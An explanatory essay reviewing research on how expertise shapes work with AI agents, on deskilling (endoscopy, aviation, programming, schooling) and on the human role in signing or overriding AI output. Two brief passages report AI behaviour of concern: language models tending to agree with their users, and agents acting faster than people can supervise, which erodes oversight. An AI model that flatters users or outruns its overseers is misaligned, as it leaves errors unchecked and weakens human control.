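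What people did still predicted the outcome much better than what they had said. People who were observed to be more involved tended to understand more (a correlation of 0.73) but produce less complete notebooks (−0.59). Stated involvement was only weakly related to observed involvement.

Ma and colleagues studied 20 people from one company using one agent on one task, so they offer these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Differences between the eight experts and 12 novices can depend on one or two people. The experts rated their own expertise, and nobody knows whether they would have done well on the task without AI.

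### Experts in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes a much larger sample, about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session and listed the decisions in it. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

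Sorting decisions into planning and execution can hide important choices. In the notebook task, a classifier could count the formula that defines who has left as execution because it looks like a line of code, yet the whole result depends on it. A person can therefore make most of the planning decisions and still let the agent make the most important one.

The language model also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. This rating is closer to a measure of domain expertise than a job title is. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which accounting rules a script must follow. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

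| | Novice sessions | Sessions with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Failed after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |
| Agent's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (expert) |
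| Words of output per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 (expert) |

Most of the difference in success was between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs.

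The AI takes longer chains of action for experts than for novices, but the difference shrinks when similar sessions are compared. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the family of AI model, Anthropic found 9 percent more actions with each step up the expertise scale. This adds up to about 41 percent more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with more than twice as many in the unadjusted figures. Much of the raw difference therefore reflects which tasks experts bring and which models they use.

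Different working conditions may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Ma and colleagues, whose most careful experts got the least done. Many Claude Code users probably work on projects they know, without the half-hour limit in Ma's study, so they can give a precise instruction and let the agent carry it out. One of Ma's experts described working this way on the job, reading only summaries of what the agent had done, but started the study task by hand because the dataset was unfamiliar.

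Experienced programmers seem to divide the work in a similar way. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers observed 13 developers with at least three years' experience and surveyed 99. The developers planned the work, gave the agents only a few tasks at a time, and supervised them. They did not always read the code, but they handled the most important parts of their software themselves. Both studies suggest that experts who know enough to write a plan can delegate a lot of the execution without giving up control of the plan.

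### How a model judged expertise and success

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 assess users' expertise and success from the transcripts, without testing their knowledge or asking whether they got what they needed. Claude assessed expertise by how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. For success, it assessed whether the user had achieved their goal. A verified success also required at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as code that passed its tests, a saved version of the work, or explicit confirmation from the user.

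Both judgments therefore come from the same transcript. If a session goes badly because the agent misunderstands the task, the user's instructions may look vaguer, and the model may rate the user's expertise lower. Some of the link between expertise and success would then come from the method. This resembles label leakage but is milder, because the passing tests and saved versions are evidence that does not depend on the model's rating of the user.

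Those signs may appear more often in an expert's session than in a novice's even when the work is the same, because people who program regularly tend to save versions and run tests routinely. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. The looser measure, at least partial success, is less sensitive to such habits. The gap there is proportionally smaller, with novices at 77 percent and users at intermediate level and above at 91 to 92 percent.

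Verified success also doesn't establish that the work was right. A notebook with label leakage could run without errors, please its author, be saved, and so count as a verified success. The measure could miss flawed results like the 11 models in the notebook study, and novices would be less likely than experts to object to them in the transcript. If so, the true difference between experts and novices could be larger than the measured one.

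Anthropic notes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard, so it compared the ratings with automatic records and a stronger model's judgments. It excluded sessions in which a program, rather than a person, gave the instructions, and it could not see whether anyone later used the code. Anthropic also sells the product it studied. Still, the pattern held among sessions with the same kind of work, similar estimated value and the same broad type of occupation, so it is probably not due only to experts choosing easier tasks.

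### Experience with the tool

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures users' experience with the tool in sessions, not their knowledge of the task. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. At around 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop.

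Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in which more automatic approval does not mean less oversight. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

The figures are consistent with that view but do not establish it. People who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they need fewer interruptions to exercise the same control. An agent that runs freely also gives its user more to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), but 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users let about 91 percent of turns pass without interrupting, and nobody knows how many of those contained an error.

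Other explanations don't involve skill in supervising. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people eventually changing that setting. Anthropic has since made a more automatic mode the default, so new users no longer start from the same point. People who disliked the agent's work had probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remained are a selected group. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

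Counts of interruptions and rejections also miss much of what people do, because someone can supervise an agent closely and rarely do either. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers watched the agent work in real time for 95 percent of the responses that changed code, and reviewed the changes afterward for 67 percent. They stopped the agent early in only 11 percent of prompts and rejected its changes 10 percent of the time, preferring to ask for corrections. They needed an average of 11.2 prompts to add a feature and 6.3 to fix a bug.

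Neither of Anthropic's analyses combines the two kinds of experience, with the tool and with the subject, so we can't tell from them whether a designer with 750 sessions interrupts at the right moments in a data-science task or only feels more comfortable letting the agent run. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it and see whether it works. In fields where checking the result takes the same knowledge as producing it, practice with the tool may be a much weaker substitute for knowledge of the subject.

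### Does AI level differences in skill or amplify them?

Economists have asked whether AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers, which would make it a leveller, or widens it, which would make it an amplifier. The answer requires four numbers. If *E*₀ and *N*₀ are the performance of experts and novices without AI, and *E*₁ and *N*₁ their performance with it, AI levels the difference when

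*E*₁ − *N*₁ < *E*₀ − *N*₀.

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Anthropic measured people working without AI. They found that experts do better than novices in some respects when both use an agent, but the gap might have been larger without one. A higher success rate among experts therefore does not prove amplification, and these results cannot settle the dispute.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise several early studies that compared AI's effect on more and less skilled workers. Most found that AI narrowed the gap between them. When 5,172 customer-support workers received an AI assistant, they resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Novice and less skilled workers gained 30 to 34 percent, while the most experienced gained little. In an experiment with 758 consultants, on tasks that the AI could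 do well, it improved the performance of the weaker half by about 43 percent and the stronger half by about 17 percent.

Later results were less uniform. Kenyan entrepreneurs who received business advice from an AI did no better on average, because those with strong businesses gained and those with weak ones lost. Among more than 160,000 software developers, experienced ones accounted for most of the gains. Even in the consultants' experiment, people with AI were less likely than people without it to reach the right answer on a task beyond the AI's abilities.

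An (2025), in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, tries to reconcile these results by distinguishing routine work from complex work. On routine work, AI can supply a competent answer, which lifts novices to a level experts had already reached. On complex work, the user must define the problem, judge the answer and direct the revisions, and An argues that experts do all three better. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so an expert's corrections improve the work, while a novice's mistaken ones make it worse.

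The argument describes the notebook task well, but the evidence for it is thin. At a small software company, An observed about 10 to 20 colleagues without giving them the same tasks or scoring their work blind, and presents the result as hypotheses to test. The consultants' experiment, An's main support, does not isolate the effect of complexity, since its two kinds of task differed in whether the AI could do them, and a model can do some complex tasks but fail at simple ones.

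At least two explanations compete. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that ambiguity matters more than complexity. It reports that AI gives consistent gains on structured tasks, including complex ones, while results on ambiguous tasks depend on how people use it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) emphasises who decides what to accept. The support assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations, so it passed their methods on to novices. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended advice and had to decide for themselves which parts to follow.

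An experiment by Cruces and colleagues fits poorly with a simple version of any of these explanations. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from a fictional boss describing a business problem, along with several sources of information. Participants had to find the cause and reply with a proposed solution, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The task required reasoning and judgment and had no single correct reply, and participants could accept or ignore what the assistant wrote. Yet the assistant narrowed the gap between people with more and less education by about three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations.

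This study still doesn't test domain expertise, because the researchers designed the problem to require no specialist knowledge. The gap between people with more and less education most likely narrowed because GPT-4.1 was good at this particular task, so participants who relied on it heavily scored well even with little effort of their own. Some of the gap may have remained because people with more education used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts.

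*HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026), a small study of an agent for scientific visualisation, has the same limitation. Three visualisation experts, four scientists from other fields and five novices used the agent to make images from scientific data, such as a simulated hurricane. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took, and even the novices answered 95 percent of the questions about the images correctly. In the last task, where participants could choose how involved to be, two of the three experts and three of the four scientists let the agent work alone, but only two of the five novices did. However, the researchers had left out their most demanding case, where expertise was most likely to matter, because novices might not have understood it.

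The AI's reliability explains more of these results than the task's complexity does. The figures from the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues implied that novices can outscore experts when the AI is usually right but fall behind when it is often wrong. On this account, complexity and ambiguity matter because they make errors more likely and harder to see, and those effects can shrink as models improve. The explanation is untested, because no experiment has varied an agent's reliability while keeping the task's complexity and ambiguity the same.

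The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. The novices in the notebook task produced more complete notebooks than the experts but understood their work far less. An employer who saw only the finished notebooks could conclude that the agent had made expertise unnecessary. Time may also change the result. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI narrowed differences in skill under a short time limit and widened them without one. If participants had been given several days for the notebook, as the original job applicants were, the experts might have finished their work as well as understood it, while the novices would have had little left to do except check theirs.

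## What happens to skill when the aid does the work

Checking an aid's work takes skill, and people build and keep much of that skill by doing the work themselves. When an aid does the work, they practise less. Their unaided performance may decline, and so may their ability to tell when the aid is wrong. People who can't judge an aid get little from checking it, so they rely on it more and practise even less.

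The checking inequality shows how this loop could sustain itself. In the earlier example, checking was worth an expert's time if more than 6.25 percent of notebooks contained an error. Suppose 8 percent do, but the expert has a busy year and leaves everything to the agent. Afterwards, the expert needs 12 minutes for a check instead of 10 and finds 60 percent of errors instead of 80. This raises the threshold to 10 percent, so checking is no longer worth the time, although the agent makes as many errors as before.

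These figures only illustrate the mechanism. The studies below test parts of the loop, mostly whether people perform worse without an aid after using one. None follows the same people through the whole loop.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had, while a novice who has always worked with AI may never acquire it. Either person may be helpless when the aid fails, but the novice's gap could be harder to close. A hospital can detect a decline in experienced doctors by comparing their results with their earlier ones, and those doctors remember what careful unaided work involves. A novice has no earlier results to compare with, may not know what is missing, and needs full training from someone who has the skill. Such teachers become scarce if a whole generation learns with the aid, much as Bainbridge feared for automated plants. This reasoning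 is plausible, but the studies below did not compare how quickly the two groups recover.

Missing skills are also hard to see in usage data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have. Anthropic's coding sessions, for example, show that experts succeed more often than novices, but not whether the novices are becoming experts. The paper adds that controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Neither kind of evidence can settle whether AI is eroding learning at scale, so the paper does not conclude that it is.

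### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling in experts comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps, which switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before this change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

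A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the many other things that changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of these procedures, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas.

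Age probably explains little of the fall. Endoscopists found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones, so a five-point drop in the share of older patients would lower detection by only about one percentage point. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often. After the researchers adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

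The results with the software switched on are another reason for caution, because endoscopists then found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before the software arrived. Randomised trials have found that such software raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI had made the endoscopists worse at finding them. They add that the same effect could have lowered unaided detection in the trials and made the software look more useful than it is. The study had no comparison group of centres that had not introduced AI, which could have helped decide between these explanations.

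The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 percent, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against other trends over time as the cause because experienced endoscopists' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months, but that also counts against a loss of ability within three months of using AI. They suspect that endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. That would be a change in attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

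### Did other endoscopists lose skill?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 endoscopists in Norway before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that is easier to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory analysis.

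| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Norway:** 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway:** 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Poland:** 19 experienced endoscopists (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the two periods without AI. The less experienced group's apparent gain disappeared when the analysis accounted for which endoscopist performed each colonoscopy. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped.

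The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians includes a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The experienced Norwegians also had no measurable benefit from the software, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill. The less experienced group had many more months of practice by the final period, and ordinary learning could have hidden some harm. Three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that period.

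*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) provides longer follow-up from a Japanese hospital, covering 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, half of them in rooms with AI. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients beforehand continued to improve, while the others showed no clear change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on its team.

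*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and also more large adenomas. The study did not randomise patients, so those with more serious disease may also have been examined without AI more often. Either way, an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate can hold steady while their ability to find the most important lesions changes.

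In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues have since described it, fairly, as hypothesis-generating. Sánchez, in a review, also treats it as an early signal. Later results make a large and lasting loss of skill look less likely but don't rule out a smaller one.

### Pilots and accountants

The evidence from aviation goes back further. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) suggests that thinking skills may suffer more than manual ones. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping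 track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Office workers can lose skills too, according to research that Lenharo (2026) describes in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. A group of accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. More than a decade without practice is a more convincing cause of forgetting than three months of occasional help.

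### Developers learning a new library

Novices face a different problem, because the aid can do the exercises they would have learned from. In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

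The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, so they had more practice fixing them. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to it.

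Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
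| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. This suggests that handing over the thinking lowered scores, rather than simply using AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

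The programmers were novices in Trio, but most had at least seven years' experience. People at every level of experience scored lower with AI. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone would have remembered a month later or learned on a real project. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation, but they did not test one.

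### Practice that looks like learning

High practice grades can be misleading, as a field experiment at a high school in Turkey shows. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly 1,000 students who practised mathematics with only their usual notes and textbook, with a standard GPT-4 chatbot added, or with a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor added. Practice grades were 48 percent higher with the standard chatbot than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the standard chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI.

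The tutor largely removed this harm. It gave hints without giving the answer, as KQED reports in *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practised alone. They had earned much better practice grades but had not learned measurably more. A teacher or manager who saw only the assisted work would have thought both AI groups were ahead.

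Even a few minutes of help can affect what people do next. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had online participants solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three. In their first experiment, participants who had used AI solved 57 percent of these and the others 74 percent. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment screened people before they had access to AI, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 percent:

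| Second experiment | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI (277) | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI (308) | 71% | 10% |
| – mainly asked it for answers (189) | 65% | 13% |
| – asked for hints or clarification (82) | 76% | 5% |
| – did not use it (37) | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, although the groups had started with similar scores. The groups still differed in ways the short pretest could not detect, since people who ignored the AI did better than those who never had it. The overall difference in skipping could also be due to chance. Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the drop probably came from missed practice and less willingness to try, rather than from losing a skill they already had.

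*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was no longer available.

Such differences may grow over years of practice, or people may have time to correct them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a style of practice that the paper associates with AI was linked to slower improvement, but this was not true of users connected to two elite competitions. One possible reason is that these competitions ban AI, so people who let it replace their practice are less likely to qualify. If so, the most skilled users look unharmed partly because their group tends to exclude people who relied on AI in this way.

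### Worries about skill, and reasons not to worry

In a survey of US health-care workers published in June 2026 and reported by Lenharo, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey did not test anyone's skills, and people can misjudge how AI affects their work, as the experienced programmers did when they thought it had saved them time.

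Similar worries have proved exaggerated before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Some 15 to 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The old skill mattered less because surgeons could use the new technique to fix the problems it caused. AI agents may also become able to correct their own failures, but in the notebook study, having agents review the work did not reveal the label leakage.

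As one skill declines, people may also have more time for another. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps could put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the Polish endoscopists had improved at anything else.

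AI can also teach. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo (2025) replaced traditional homework with GPT-4 sessions for some students in four high-school classes. Those students learned at least as much as the others, and one group learned significantly more. These results and those from Turkey suggest that a tool's design can determine whether students learn from it. Most workplace tools, however, are designed to finish the task.

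### Which skills people need to keep

If an aid is reliable enough, people can do without many of the skills it replaces. They still need the skills they use to notice its mistakes, at least while others depend on them to do so. For programming, Shen and Tamkin list these skills as finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it. They consider remembering exact syntax less important. In the notebook task, an analyst who had forgotten how to write the code that trains a model could still catch the agent's mistake by asking where the label came from.

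Doing and checking are harder to separate in other work. An endoscopist can catch a polyp that the software missed only by searching the whole bowel, so a hospital that relies on its endoscopists for this cannot let them lose the skill of searching.

Even where doing a task and checking it are separate skills, people may learn to check by doing. The programmers without AI were best at finding errors, probably because they had made more of their own and had to fix them. Someone who only reviews an agent's code would miss that experience. Training in checking might replace it, but none of these experiments included such training.

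## What it means to cede agency

Agency is a person's capacity to set the aim of the work, make its decisions, understand them and answer for them. A person can cede part of this capacity and keep the rest. For example, a physician who has lost the skill to check an AI system's work may still be the person who signs it.

Suppose a patient has coughed for two months and lost weight. An AI system reads the medical record and drafts a diagnosis of pneumonia, with antibiotics and a follow-up visit in six weeks. The hospital acts on a draft only after a physician signs it. A busy physician glances at this one and signs.

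The physician did not set the aim. The system looked for the most likely explanation, but the physician might have wanted to rule out lung cancer first. The system also made the decisions, such as which symptoms to count and how long the patient can safely wait. The physician does not understand these decisions because the draft gave only a short case for pneumonia. The physician still has to answer for the diagnosis, but can do so only in part. If the patient turns out to have cancer, the physician will take the blame but will not be able to explain why cancer seemed unlikely.

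The physician still has complete formal authority. The hospital could not have issued the diagnosis without the physician's signature, and the physician was free not to sign.

People can also divide the four parts differently. A physician who tells the system to rule out cancer and accepts its answer has set the aim but handed over the decisions. A student who follows a senior colleague's reasoning understands decisions they did not make. Of the four parts, understanding probably depends most on expertise. An experienced physician could regain that understanding by reading the record for ten minutes, while a designer in the notebook study might have read the code for an hour without seeing what was wrong with the invented label.

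### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux classify human roles by what happens if the person does nothing. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it, as with the physician who signs the draft. It is corrective if the process would run anyway and the person can stop or change it, as with a physician who can recall letters that a system sends automatically. They compare constitutive involvement to a gate and corrective involvement to a switch.

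The distinction depends on cause and effect, not on how hard anyone thinks. A required signature is constitutive even if the signer never reads the document. Someone at a switch may therefore protect patients better than someone at a gate, if they have the time, information and preparation to notice problems. One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that the roles conflict, because someone who has to keep a process running is poorly placed to question it.

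People can also exercise corrective control by setting limits in advance. A hospital might forbid the system to close any case of unexplained weight loss without a scan, and revise the rule as staff learn how the system behaves. People then still control the aim, although nobody reviews each diagnosis as it happens. Baum and Laux suggest that such limits may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to correct step by step.

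A person who is well placed to intervene may still lack an independent view. In one example, an intensive care clinician can override a system that warns when patients are deteriorating. After long use, though, the clinician comes to see danger much as the system represents it, even when overruling an alert.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make every such role harder to fill. Users must pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them. They take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, and they stop practising the skills that supervision requires. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may train agents on feedback from people who have stopped checking, which could reinforce the flaws those people missed.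 Individual steps in this argument have some support, but the evidence on lost skill is mixed.

If the argument is right, a gate can become a formality without any change in the rules, and organisations may still have reasons to keep it. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing" for mentioning a human in the loop mainly to make a system look good. They point to a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could have benefited from claiming human involvement without explaining what the person did. They also cite Green, who argued in 2022 that human oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

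Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether there is evidence that the person affects the outcome. A low override rate alone cannot settle this, since people may rarely overrule the system because it is accurate or the cases are simple, as Sánchez points out.

### Who takes the blame

A nominal role can also harm the person who holds it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes cases where people blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

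One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, although plant managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters and the information in the control room was misleading. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

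The concept excuses only some of the people who are blamed for an automated error. A physician who had time to read the record but signed without reading it had control and did not use it. If the hospital allowed only two minutes per patient, the physician had hardly any control, though the signature looks the same in both cases.

Physicians also face legal risk whether they follow AI advice or reject it. As Sánchez explains, they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow wrong advice, or for ignoring available information if they reject correct advice. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one physician expected the doctor to be at fault even when the machine was wrong, and participants were wary of the legal risk of disagreeing with it. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article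 reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

Experiments suggest that the two risks are unequal. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public and physicians to judge a fictional lawsuit. A physician treats a woman with ovarian cancer after consulting the hospital's AI, which recommends either a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

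| | US adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In all six comparisons between physicians who gave the same dose, the one who had followed the AI received the higher average rating, though two of the differences could easily be due to chance. All three groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who had rejected advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, whether the physician accepted the advice made little difference to the rating. A physician who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore have some reason to go along with the AI, although even the lowest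 ratings were above the middle of the scale, and rating a physician is different from reaching a verdict.

Jurors may also care about how a physician reached a decision. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who saw no brain bleed on a scan that an AI had flagged as abnormal. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75 percent of jurors found a failure in the duty of care. That fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The extra reading did not change the radiologist's conclusion, but it may have persuaded some jurors that the radiologist had exercised independent judgment.

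What jurors know about the AI also affects whom they side with. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half of the participants in another experiment sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a bleed. Only a third did so after learning how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

### Is deference wrong if the aid is right?

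A careless signature can lead to errors and misplaced blame. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that automation bias can be wrong for other reasons too. In what they call weak automation bias, a person follows the aid without looking at accessible evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this a form of negligence unless an unreasonable workload made checking impractical. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this deference, meaning that the person treats the system's judgment as more authoritative than their own because it comes from the system.

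They describe a radiologist whose system classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist recognizes the lump's spiky edges and the patient's history of heavy smoking as warning signs and concludes that the lump is probably not benign, but still defers to the system and sends the patient home without follow-up.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such deference interferes with the radiologist's autonomy, because the radiologist acts against their own belief. They concede that this argument does not cover a radiologist who is unsure and trusts the system more than themselves. But if that radiologist trusted the system just as much after seeing it make repeated errors, they might no longer be exercising the capacity to revise their beliefs. Institutions can also lead people to stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide, for example by demanding a long justification for departing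 from the system's advice.

Their other argument is that people affected by a life-and-death decision are owed someone who weighs the reasons in their particular case and can justify the result. A radiologist who says "the system is usually right" gives a reason to trust the system but doesn't address the spiky edges or the smoking. Jovchevski and colleagues even consider an error from this kind of deference morally worse than the same error from a fully autonomous system, because the human was there to exercise judgment.

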